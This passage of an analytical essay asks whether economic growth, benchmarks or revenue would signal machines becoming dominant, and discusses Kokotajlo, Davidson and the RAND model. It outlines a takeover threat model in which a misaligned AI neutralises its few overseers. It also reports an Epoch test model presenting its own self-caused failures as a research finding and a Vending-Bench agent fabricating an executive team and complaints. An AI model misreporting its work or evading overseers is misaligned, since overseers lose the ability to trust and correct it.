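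He reasons that people usually build a worse version of a technology before a better one, and that a slightly worse version of something enormously valuable is already worth a lot. Observers would therefore see AI revenue in the trillions, then growth rates that no rich country has ever had, and only then systems able to overpower everyone.

### The point of no return

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argues that economic growth is only loosely connected to what people most need to predict, the point of no return. He defines this as the day when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, though he expects it to be a drawn-out period. That point could come when a developer deploys a misaligned system, when the developer finishes training it, or years earlier.

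His argument rests on two delays. The first is the time between researchers developing abilities that can speed up the economy and growth accelerating. The second is the time between researchers developing abilities that can cause a point of no return and people losing control. The two sets of abilities may not arrive together, and the delays may differ in length. Suppose AI that can automate much of industry appears in 2030, but firms need six years to build the factories and robots. AI that can manipulate a government appears in 2032 and needs one year to do so. The point of no return then comes in 2033 and growth accelerates in 2036, even though the economically useful AI appeared first.

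Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the economic delay might be the longer one. New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. Firms won't replace workers with AI until the AI is cheaper, but a political faction might gladly pay a million dollars a day for a single brilliant adviser. Firms also have to design, test and manufacture new products, and compete with established companies that have already paid for their factories.

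Kokotajlo thinks an AI system might only have to neutralise the few people trying to restrain it, rather than conquer anyone. If its safety training had failed, it could support the officials who already believed that the training had worked. People could also cause a point of no return themselves. A company that dismissed the risk could use its latest AI to win the argument about it, or rival superpowers could hoard their best systems, and economic growth could stay normal because nobody was selling the technology.

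He adds that dozens of actors can already cause an existential catastrophe, while none can accelerate world growth. This supports his point about GDP but is weak evidence for early machine dominance, for the same reason that Sotala's threshold is.

Kokotajlo considers the objection that there are far more ways to be useful than to be dangerous, so growth should accelerate somewhat before AI becomes dangerous. He replies that accelerating growth might require AI to automate perhaps 30% of human tasks, an illustrative figure, and that by then it might also have automated enough tasks to cause a point of no return. His reply is compatible with a weaker version of Christiano's expectation, in which AI earns a great deal of money without visibly changing world output. Kokotajlo accepts that the market value of leading AI projects is a much better indicator than GDP. Investors pay for profits they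 expect, so valuations can rise years before output does, though investors can also be wrong.

He would judge a takeoff by the conditions in the period leading up to the point of no return:

- whether smaller failures have given people warning;
- whether the important AI systems differ from one another or are all versions of one model;
- how many people are seriously worried;
- whether many projects are making progress or only a few;
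- how strange and fast-changing the world has become.

The more fully these conditions hold, the slower Kokotajlo considers the takeoff. The list has no agreed scale, but he accepts this because he thinks measuring the right thing matters more than precision.

He thinks the point of no return could come before growth accelerates, at the same time or years after. His position is easier to defend than Christiano's because it needs only a wide and uncertain gap between the two events. It also means that slow growth today is not evidence for his view.

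### Would growth show that machines had become superior?

Most forecasts of AI's effect on growth are far below the tenfold acceleration in Cotra's definition, which would add 27 percentage points to annual growth. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists 2023 estimates of 1.5 extra points by Goldman Sachs and 2.8 by the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. By contrast, *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that Epoch AI's researchers, after working with an economic model called GATE, came to think explosive growth could happen in more scenarios than they had expected.

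The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that economists give a 14% chance to an exceptionally rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. Even in that scenario, the experts surveyed expected US growth of only about 4% a year. If they are right, machines could pass a demanding test of ability without much effect on growth, and anyone waiting for a surge in GDP would miss it. This supports Kokotajlo's view that GDP is an unreliable alarm. It doesn't show that the danger comes early, since growth might be low because people had given AI little to do, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

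### Conquest before growth

Kokotajlo's main historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not take off until around 1850. He concludes that much of the world had passed its point of no return while world output still appeared to be on its old trend.

The precedent is weaker if we look at the conquering countries instead of the whole world. The population of what is now the United Kingdom rose from about 3.9 million in 1500 to 8.6 million in 1700, growing roughly three times as fast as it had over the previous five centuries. An observer who followed the leading countries would have noticed something unusual well before 1850. Kokotajlo has since accepted that the Industrial Revolution supports his case less than he had thought. For AI, the equivalent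 would be to watch the countries and industries that adopt it first.

Kokotajlo also draws on three conquerors who succeeded with small forces. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. Afonso de Albuquerque took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz between 1510 and 1515, which gave Portugal, a country of little more than a million people, a commanding position in Indian Ocean trade. Kokotajlo concludes from such cases that a modest advantage can be enough, because a conqueror can start small and use each gain to make the next.

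Historians object that this gives the newcomers too much credit. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), stresses that most who fought on Cortés's side were indigenous people with their own reasons for opposing the Aztecs. Smallpox killed a large part of the capital's population during the war. Pizarro arrived just after an Inca civil war, and an independent Inca state survived until 1572. The Portuguese held ports and sea lanes but little inland territory. They failed to take Aden, and by the mid-1500s much of the spice trade was again passing through the Red Sea.

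These objections show that technology alone did not win the wars. They do not show that economic superiority was required, though, because epidemics and alliances are not forms of economic superiority. They suggest that a machine with a small economic base would need to exploit divisions among humans, for example by gaining human allies, as in Karnofsky's scenario. The Portuguese case shows that a small power can control the chokepoints of a much larger economy without governing the people in it.

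From 1945 to 1949, the United States had economic superiority but did not achieve world domination. It produced roughly half of the world's manufactured goods and was the only country with atomic bombs, yet it did not stop the Soviet Union from installing communist governments in eastern Europe, blockading Berlin or testing its own bomb in August 1949. American leaders had few bombs at first and little wish for another war. In Pimpale's terms, they lacked the political will for a decisive advantage.

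China lost the First Opium War (1839–42) to Britain despite having the larger economy. In 1820 China produced about a third of world output and Britain about a twentieth. Britain could attack China's coast and rivers with steamships and guns, while China had no means of attacking Britain. Britain forced China to cede Hong Kong, open five ports and pay an indemnity. It did not go on to govern China, so its victory fell well short of dominance in the sense used here.

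Either side can cite the war as evidence. Total output clearly did not decide it, which supports Kokotajlo's view. But Britain was much richer per person and already industrialising, so a supporter of Christiano could reply that economic superiority did come first and that total output is a bad measure of it.

### How scholars measure the power of states

Political scientists have long had the same problem measuring the power of countries. A widely used measure is the Composite Index of National Capability, which the Correlates of War project compiles. It averages a country's shares of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel.

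Beckley (2018) argues in *The Power of Nations* that gross totals of this kind are misleading. A country with a large population produces a lot but also has to feed, police and govern its people, and it can use only what remains against a rival. He recommends measuring net resources, which are assets minus liabilities. As a simple proxy he multiplies GDP by GDP per person, so that a country scores highly only if it is both large and efficient.

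The two measures disagree about the United States and China. These are approximate figures for 2016.

| Share of world total | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 4% | 19% |
| Urban population | 7% | 20% |
| Iron and steel production | 5% | 50% |
| Energy consumption | 17% | 23% |
| Military spending | 36% | 13% |
| Military personnel | 7% | 11% |
| **Average (composite index)** | **about 13%** | **about 23%** |

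China leads the United States on the composite index by a factor of almost two. American GDP in that year was about $18.7 trillion, or $58,000 per person, and Chinese GDP was about $11.2 trillion, or $8,100 per person. Multiplying GDP by GDP per person puts the United States ahead by a factor of about twelve. Adjusting for lower prices in China reduces this lead to a factor of roughly four.

Beckley's measure explains Britain's dominance over China in the nineteenth century better than total output does, though not perfectly. His index multiplies GDP by output per person, so a country with population N and output per person y scores Ny². Britain had a fifteenth of China's population around 1840, so it needed more than √15, or about 3.9, times China's output per person to score higher. Estimates of Britain's lead range from about three to five times, so the index doesn't clearly show which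 country was stronger when the First Opium War began. By 1870, Britain was clearly ahead on the index.

Measures of machine power can likewise be gross or net. A gross measure, which might add up chips, electricity and running copies, would overstate the power of an AI sector that spent nearly all its income on electricity and replacement chips. Beckley's idea of subtracting costs suits machines well, but his formula does not. It equals Y²/N, where Y is output and N, for machines, would be the number of copies. An operator could run twice as many copies at half the speed, produce the same output, and halve the score. Subtracting the running costs directly would be better.

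Indices of national power are also based on the assumption that a government can use its country's resources, and this assumption has no equivalent for AI systems that own nothing.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might gain a decisive strategic advantage through growth alone, without attacking anyone. Davidson examines this idea in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The essay, which he describes as speculative, sets aside military intervention.

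If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them never changes. Davidson thinks AI could end this stability. Once machines can do both mental and physical work, a country can turn output into more labour, which produces more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy expanded. He models it with

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is starting output and k sets the strength of the feedback. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so a larger economy grows faster. Take a leader with an output of 60, a follower with 40, and k = 0.001. They begin with growth rates of 6% and 4%.

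| Year | Leader | Follower | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The leader's output becomes infinite shortly before year 17, so the equation must stop describing the economy before then. The leader has most of the world's output well before that point.

Trade complicates the argument, because trading partners behave like one large economy. The United States has about 25% of world output. If the other 75% formed a bloc, it would outgrow the United States. A country or alliance therefore needs more than half of world output at the start. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates a comparable rise would give the United States about 70%. He says the United States and its allies already have more than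 half.

No country is self-sufficient, and a sudden end to trade would reduce output. Making advanced chips, for instance, requires specialised equipment and skills from several countries. But Davidson points out that if every country's output fell to a third, the leader would keep its share of the total. The loss would also be brief if output were doubling every year or faster.

He finds another objection much harder to answer: followers can copy the leader. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods, and OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model helped others reproduce it. Commercial incentives would also help followers catch up. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American companies would compete to sell their AI's services to, say, German manufacturers, and German factories would build the new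 robots. To prevent this, the US government would have to block profitable sales and make its own country poorer for a time.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that people spy, leak and copy at human speed, so a stolen design would soon be out of date if AI was improving much faster than that. The commenter thought that even a small nation could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, unless others attacked or blockaded it. That is a large exception, given that Pimpale describes an incentive to sabotage a leader.

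Davidson concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. A US-led alliance opposing authoritarian countries might make that effort, or a small group that had seized power might. The leader could then make its position permanent by taking resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

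Davidson also considers a single company with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. But Davidson estimates that capital would double about once a year just after machines could do all human work. At that rate the company would need almost nine years to overtake the rest of the world, even if the rest of the world's capital did not grow. He thought success was unlikely but "strikingly plausible", and later became less sceptical because very rapid progress in software might shorten the doubling time.

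### RAND's model of two economies

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks when a temporary lead in AI would grow and when it would fade. He models a leader and a follower, and measures the gaps between them in technology, AI use, hardware and capital. The leader gets a head start of 3 to 24 months, which then dies away. Whether the gaps then grow or shrink depends on feedback.

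In the simplest case hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly. Two equations then describe the system:

change in technology gap = λₓ × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λ_z × deployment gap

The number λₓ is negative when the follower catches up by copying and positive when better AI helps the leader build still better AI. λ_z is the equivalent for deployment, and Sytsma always makes it negative. β is how much the leader learns from using AI widely, and ρ is how much use increases as technology improves. The gap grows without limit if λₓ is positive or if βρ is greater than λₓλ_z.

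Under the second of these conditions, a lead can grow even when technology spreads. In one of Sytsma's examples, λₓ and λ_z are both −0.2, so either gap alone would halve in about three and a half years. But β and ρ are both 0.9, so βρ is 0.81, far greater than the 0.04 for λₓλ_z, and the lead grows. In another example, progress has stalled and βρ is only 0.005, compared with 0.0625 for λₓλ_z, so the follower catches up.

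A shortage of hardware slows the leader but can also protect its lead. A richer leader can buy more chips and data centres, learn more from using them and become richer still, while the follower cannot afford to keep up.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values. The follower caught up in roughly a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years, equivalent to growing about 26 percentage points faster every year. In the remaining runs, the lead was growing but often small, and the leader was about 30% richer on average after 20 years.

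These shares depend on the parameter ranges Sytsma chose, so they should not be read as probabilities. He drew λₓ uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50, so in five-eighths of the draws AI was already improving itself when the simulation began. Those draws account for 96% of the hundredfold leads. He derived the upper limit of 0.50 by assuming that automated research speeds up software progress fourfold, that half of software progress matters for technology in general, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. He had no data for β and ρ, so he used the whole range from 0 to 1.

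Sytsma tested cases in which the follower waited until the leader was five times richer, then tried to restrict both the leader's AI development and its hardware. When AI was improving itself, even strong restrictions prevented a hundredfold lead in only about 12% of cases. Without self-improvement, they prevented it in 93%, although this figure comes from fewer than a hundred runs. Imposing restrictions earlier usually helped more than making them stronger.

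The model assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, works reliably and stays under human control. Its leader is a group of people with obedient machines, so the model cannot show machines becoming dominant. Sytsma also says that an economic lead doesn't by itself let one side coerce the other, and he leaves open how wealth would become political or military power. The American experience after 1945 suggests that turning wealth into such power is far from automatic.

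### How long would it take to pass half of world output?

Let s be an economy's share of world output, g its annual growth rate and h the growth rate of everyone else. It passes half of world output after

t = ln[(1 − s) / s] ÷ ln[(1 + g) / (1 + h)]

years. The table assumes that the rest of the world grows by 2% a year. One column starts from 25%, the American share, and the other from 1%, which could stand for a group of companies that machines run by themselves.

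| Growth advantage (percentage points a year) | Years to pass half, starting from 25% | Years to pass half, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 44 | 183 |
| 3.8 | 30 | 126 |
| 10 | 12 | 49 |
| 26 | 5 | 20 |

The two smaller advantages come from RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, which compares a world with autonomous AI agents to one that keeps AI as a tool. The agent world grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, with a median difference of 2.6. Applying these figures here assumes that one country adopts agents while all the others keep AI as a tool, which rivals would be unlikely to do for 30 years. The 26-point advantage is the one that produces Sytsma's hundredfold lead.

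At ordinary rates of growth, machines would take decades to reach economic superiority, and everyone would see it coming. The warning would shrink to a few years only if they grew far faster than any large economy ever has. Machine-run companies that started with 1% of world output would need 20 years even with the largest advantage in the table. If machines became dominant within a decade from such a small base, they would probably have done it by some means other than growth.

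### What would settle the order of events

Observers could measure at least part of the two delays in Kokotajlo's argument by recording how long the price of each new ability takes to fall below the wage of the workers it could replace. If the best systems stay very expensive for years, a government or a political faction could use them long before most firms could. If their price falls below that wage within months, the economic effects should follow sooner, though firms would still need time to reorganise.

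They could also compare how quickly different institutions adopt AI. Kokotajlo's order becomes more likely if armies, ministries and AI companies depend on systems that the rest of the economy has barely begun to use. If shops and factories adopt AI first, that order becomes less likely, because people would see large profits, and probably some costly failures, before machines had access to anything decisive.

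Attempts to take power back from machines would be more direct evidence. If world output was doubling every four years and governments could still withdraw AI from their most important institutions, Christiano's order would have held up to that point. If a government tried and failed to withdraw AI while output was still growing 3% a year, Kokotajlo's warning would have been right. A government can only learn which situation it is in by trying.

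## Testing economic superiority

Growth may accelerate late or not at all, so several people have tried to define economic superiority by the work machines can do. Researchers have tested it by giving machines real jobs, and economists have looked for signs of it in national accounts.

### Thresholds from companies and employers

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems "that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition concerns ability, not income or control. It leaves open whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or pay, and whether physical work counts.

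Counting physical work makes the threshold much harder for software alone to reach. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, and that the tasks they can do take up 34% of working hours. If the three-quarters is also a share of time, physical work fills about 45% of all hours. Software without a body would then have to outperform people at about nine-tenths of the remaining work to outperform them at half of all work.

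A second definition sets a profit threshold. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and its main backer, Microsoft, had privately agreed that OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. The companies did not publish the clause, so the figure comes from press reports. Profit is also a poor measure of ability. The oil company Saudi Aramco earned more than $100 billion in 2023, while an AI company whose machines could do every job might earn little if rivals sold equally good ones cheaply.

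The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI changed twice. In October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with it until an independent expert panel verified AGI. According to statements collected by Willison (2026), the companies said in February 2026 that the contract's definition of AGI had not changed, and in April they announced new terms under which OpenAI's payments run through 2030. The Decoder reported that the AGI clause was gone.

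In 2025, Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a third threshold, the economic Turing test. An employer takes on an agent for a month or more and then decides whether to keep it. If the employer would keep it and it turns out to be a machine, it has passed for that job. Mann would call AI transformative once it passed for about half of all jobs, weighted by pay. An employer would notice missed deadlines and repeated mistakes that a short exam cannot reveal. But in most jobs the employer would also discover within a month that the agent was a machine, so in a practical version the employer would know this when deciding whether to keep it.

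### Graded samples of work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, came closer to testing the charter's definition. It covered 44 well-paid and mostly digital occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a legal document or a spreadsheet. The tasks took an expert seven hours on average.

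For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a machine's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took them over an hour on average. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for its GPT-5.2.

These rates include ties, so a score above 50% does not necessarily mean that machines win more often than they lose. The comparison was not perfectly blind, because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Human graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

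Some newer results are point scores from a variant called GDPval-AA v2. Vellum lists 1,853 points for Claude Fable 5.1 and 1,824 for Claude Opus 5. These scores rank the two models but don't measure either against a professional.

A machine can be worth using well before it is superior. Suppose an expert lets the machine try first, spends one hour checking the result, and does the whole seven-hour task again if the attempt is not good enough. With a success rate of w, the expert spends on average

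1 + (1 − w) × 7

hours on each task. At 47.6% this comes to about 4.7 hours, a saving of a third, although the machine fails more often than it succeeds. The saving also depends on having an expert who can recognise a failure.

GDPval tasks are easier than a job in that each prompt contains everything the model needs to know, and the model answers only once. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or talking to other people, and found that models did worse when given less context.

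### Whole freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested machines on 240 complete projects. They bought most of these from freelancers who had already done the work for clients, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Each project came with the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. The average project had taken 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less.

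Human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the machine's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that passed. At launch in October 2025, the best agent had a rate of 2.5%.

Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale AI, published three new results in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (November 2026) relayed higher figures from a comparison Anthropic published when it released Claude Fable 5.2.

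| Model | Automation rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | 2.5% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | Anthropic, via Hinchcliffe |
| Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | Anthropic, via Hinchcliffe |
| Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Anthropic, via Hinchcliffe |

Some of the rise may come from better equipment. The Center for AI Safety gave its three models a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise the first one's work. An employer would presumably do the same, so this fairly measures what the models can do, but comparisons with the launch scores are less exact.

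The rates also depend on whether the evaluators are human. An AI judge tried by the Center for AI Safety gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. In one case, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was malformed, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file.

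To bring in price, Mazeika and colleagues calculate how much cheaper the whole set of projects becomes if a client uses the cheapest acceptable worker for each one:

saving = 1 − (total cost with the cheapest acceptable worker ÷ total cost with humans)

If a machine completes a $200 project for $50 but fails a $1,000 project, the saving is 1 − (50 + 1,000) ÷ 1,200, or 12.5%, although the machine completed half the projects. The formula leaves out the cost of the failed attempt. If that attempt also cost $50, the saving falls to about 8%.

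Failed attempts could be expensive for a client when the success rate is low. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If every attempt used the full amount, each acceptable result would cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. With a success rate of 41.3% and the same spending per attempt, the cost would fall to about $360, excluding the cost of checking the work.

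### Why the two tests disagree

GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, although both tests measure how often the machine's work is at least as good as a professional's. Project length does not seem to explain the gap. The index's freelance projects took people about four times as long as GDPval's tasks, but the Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the index do not fall as projects get longer. Models took minutes to finish some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours, but failed at jobs that people do faster, such as transcribing music.

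The kind of work explains more of the difference. Many GDPval tasks produce a document, spreadsheet or set of slides. The freelance projects often need 3D models, video or drawings, which people make by operating specialised programs and looking closely at the results. The Center for AI Safety says agents are still weakest at this kind of computer use.

A single unmet requirement can also make a whole project fail. If a project has ten requirements and a machine meets each one independently with probability p, it meets all ten with probability p^10. At p = 70% it completes about 3% of projects, and at p = 92% about 43%. Those figures are close to the first and latest scores on the Remote Labor Index, so a moderate gain in reliability could produce a jump of this size. This can only be part of the explanation, though. Longer projects probably have more requirements, and if so, machines should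 fail them more often under this formula.

The research organisation Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it gave AI systems its own regular work, including graphic design and planning research (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first try.

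Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with six newer models, and none met the standard for employees. Fable 5.2 could complete about two-fifths of a set of freelance projects but could not replace a member of staff at Epoch. Employees often have to find out what is wanted from them, which a freelance brief would state.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare machines' work with work that professionals have already finished. Neither compares machines with people who use AI, which is the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor would want. A freelancer using Fable 5.2 might now produce something better than either the old deliverable or the machine's.

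### Agents that run a business

An agent running a business has to keep making sensible decisions for months. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests this by having a model run a simulated vending machine, ordering stock by email, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with about $840 for the one person who took the test.

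The average included some very bad runs. In one, the model could not get its products into the machine. It searched for a support team that did not exist, wrote to an imaginary executive team and then announced that it had closed the business. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, the model sent an emergency complaint about unauthorised charges. An owner might reasonably prefer a manager who earned $840 every time.

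*AutoVend* (2026) is a harder test, in which agents manage a network of vending machines supplied from one warehouse and pay for each restocking visit. Four of the five agents did worse than an inventory program that follows fixed rules, which costs much less than a human manager.

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind *Vending-Bench*, tested a Claude model on a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In this test, called Project Vend, the model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people filled the shelves. The shop lost money in its first month or so. The model ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online, sold metal cubes below cost and let employees talk it into discounts. With newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, the shop later avoided losses in most weeks, although customers could still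 talk the models into bad deals.

A profitable shop would show that a machine can manage a small business under these conditions. But the model in Project Vend had little control, because Anthropic owned the shop and could close it at any time.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Economists can also look for signs of superiority in economy-wide data. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) asked whether computing and AI were about to accelerate growth sharply. He argued that the answer depends on how easily information technology can substitute for labour and other conventional inputs.

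Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how readily firms switch from one input to another when relative prices change. In a standard model with constant σ,

capital income ÷ labour income = B × (effective capital ÷ labour)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where B is a constant and effective capital counts improvements in quality as well as quantity. Nordhaus simulated an economy with σ = 1.25, which makes the exponent 0.2. If effective capital per worker then grows a thousandfold, the ratio of capital income to labour income rises about fourfold. Capital's share of income would go from a third to two-thirds. If σ is 0.8 instead, the same growth in capital cuts its share to about 8%, because labour has become the scarce input.

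Growth in the first of these economies eventually accelerates even if technology keeps improving at a constant rate. Nordhaus worked out what should appear in economic statistics as an economy approaches that acceleration, and checked six signs against mostly American data.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing down |
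| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | It was rising, but would take about a century |
| Capital goods become much cheaper | Prices were falling slowly, except for computers |
| The capital stock grows faster than output | It was growing slightly more slowly |
| Information technology comes to dominate the capital stock | Its share was rising, but would take over a century |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing down |

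The economist Robin Hanson noted in *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the data rejected four of the six predictions. Nordhaus published a revised version of the paper in 2021. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post on the paper, Nordhaus's view is that the tests suggest no singularity before 2100.

AI spending would probably change the result of the fifth test before the others. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77% more than in 2025. That money buys land and buildings as well as computers. One surge in investment does not establish a trend in the whole capital stock, but it makes extrapolating from the years before 2015 look less reliable.

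A more serious weakness of the tests is that they treat σ as fixed. AI that could do work no earlier software could do would make machines better substitutes for people, and data from before that change would give little warning of it. Nordhaus's results are good evidence that information technology up to about 2020 was not producing a singularity, but much weaker evidence about machines that can replace a whole worker.

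### Could people keep their wages and still not matter?

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that machines can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power, so his economy would meet the charter's definition. He then asks what happens to people as computing power grows.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work the economy needs more of in order to grow. Supplementary work is useful, but growth can continue without more of it. Restrepo argues that machines will eventually take over all the bottleneck work but may never take over some of the supplementary work, because the computers would be more valuable elsewhere. Fortune (2026) summarised the argument as most human work being too unimportant to automate.

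Wages in this model tend towards the opportunity cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, which is what that computing power could earn in its best alternative use. Suppose one chip performs 10^15 operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. If a person's job needs 10^14 operations per second, as Karnofsky assumes, a machine could do an hour of it for 20 cents. If it needs 10^16, the hour would cost $20. Wages would collapse in the first case but might hold up in the second. They could also hold up in the first case if demand for computing made chips much more expensive to rent.

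Labour's share of income tends to zero even if wages don't fall. This would happen if people earned 60 a year in total, owners of computing power earned 40, and only the owners' income grew, doubling every five years.

| Years | Income from work | Income from computing | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 60 | 640 | 9% |
| 50 | 60 | 40,960 | 0.15% |

In one scenario, everyone still has a job at the same wage after 50 years, but total output would barely change if they all stopped working. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praised Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms and described his main result as growth that no longer depends on human labour.

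If he is right, employment is an unreliable test of superiority. People might keep half of all jobs because machines were used for more valuable work. A labour share near zero would show that machines did the important work, but not that they received the income. The owners of the computers would receive it, as Davidson expects, for as long as their ownership was respected.

### Firms, jobs and output in 2026

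None of this has clearly begun. Most US firms still do not use AI, according to the Minneapolis Fed's figures. *A New Report Reveals Why Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon* (Potts, 2026) found a similar gap between the industry's claims and workplace research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Firms may need time to reorganise, or the agents may not yet save much after people check their work.

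AI has spread fastest in software, where it has again sped up parts of the work more than the whole. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise in proportion. Someone still has to decide what to build and find people who want it.

The clearest sign in employment is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement. Employers may be hiring fewer beginners because AI does beginners' work. That would fit the test results, since junior staff get more of the small, clearly specified tasks.

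Robots can do many physical tasks without being cheaper than people. Anthropic estimates that robots can do three-quarters of physical tasks, but they cost less than people for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Robots would therefore score highly on a test of ability even though an employer comparing costs would nearly always hire a person.

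### What AI revenue can show

Revenue is an attractive summary of how far machines have come because it measures what customers pay. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Reuters, citing one source, had reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Neither company has confirmed these figures.

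The two companies' combined revenue is about $135 billion, or about 0.11% of gross world product, which is roughly $120 trillion in 2026. If OpenAI's revenue is instead just over $40 billion, as reported earlier, the share would be about 0.09%.

Dividing revenue by world product exaggerates the companies' contribution in one way, because world product counts only the value that each firm adds. If an AI company sells $10 billion of services and pays $7 billion to rent computers, it has added $3 billion, and cloud and chip companies added most of the other $7 billion. Annualised revenue is also calculated from a recent month or so, and sales may not stay at that level for a whole year.

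The machines' share of revenue understates what they do. If a law firm pays $1,000 for an AI system that saves it $50,000 of work, only the $1,000 appears in the AI company's revenue. A student who uses a free chatbot adds nothing to that revenue. Competition could also push prices down, so the machines' share might fall even as they did more of the world's work.

The share is an even worse measure of control. The money belongs to the two companies, whose managers and investors decide how to spend it. A machine could produce a tenth of world output under close human supervision, while a much smaller system that ran every bank's payments network could be very hard to switch off.

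### A result that would count

The best evidence would come from the choices employers make when they pay the full price. Researchers could take a random sample of jobs, including physical ones, weight them by pay, and offer each employer a choice between a machine, a person, and a person using AI. The machine's price would include computing, repairs and the people who supervise it. After six months the employers would choose again. If they still chose the machine over both alternatives in jobs that made up more than half of all pay, machines would have surpassed humans economically in a sense close to the charter's.

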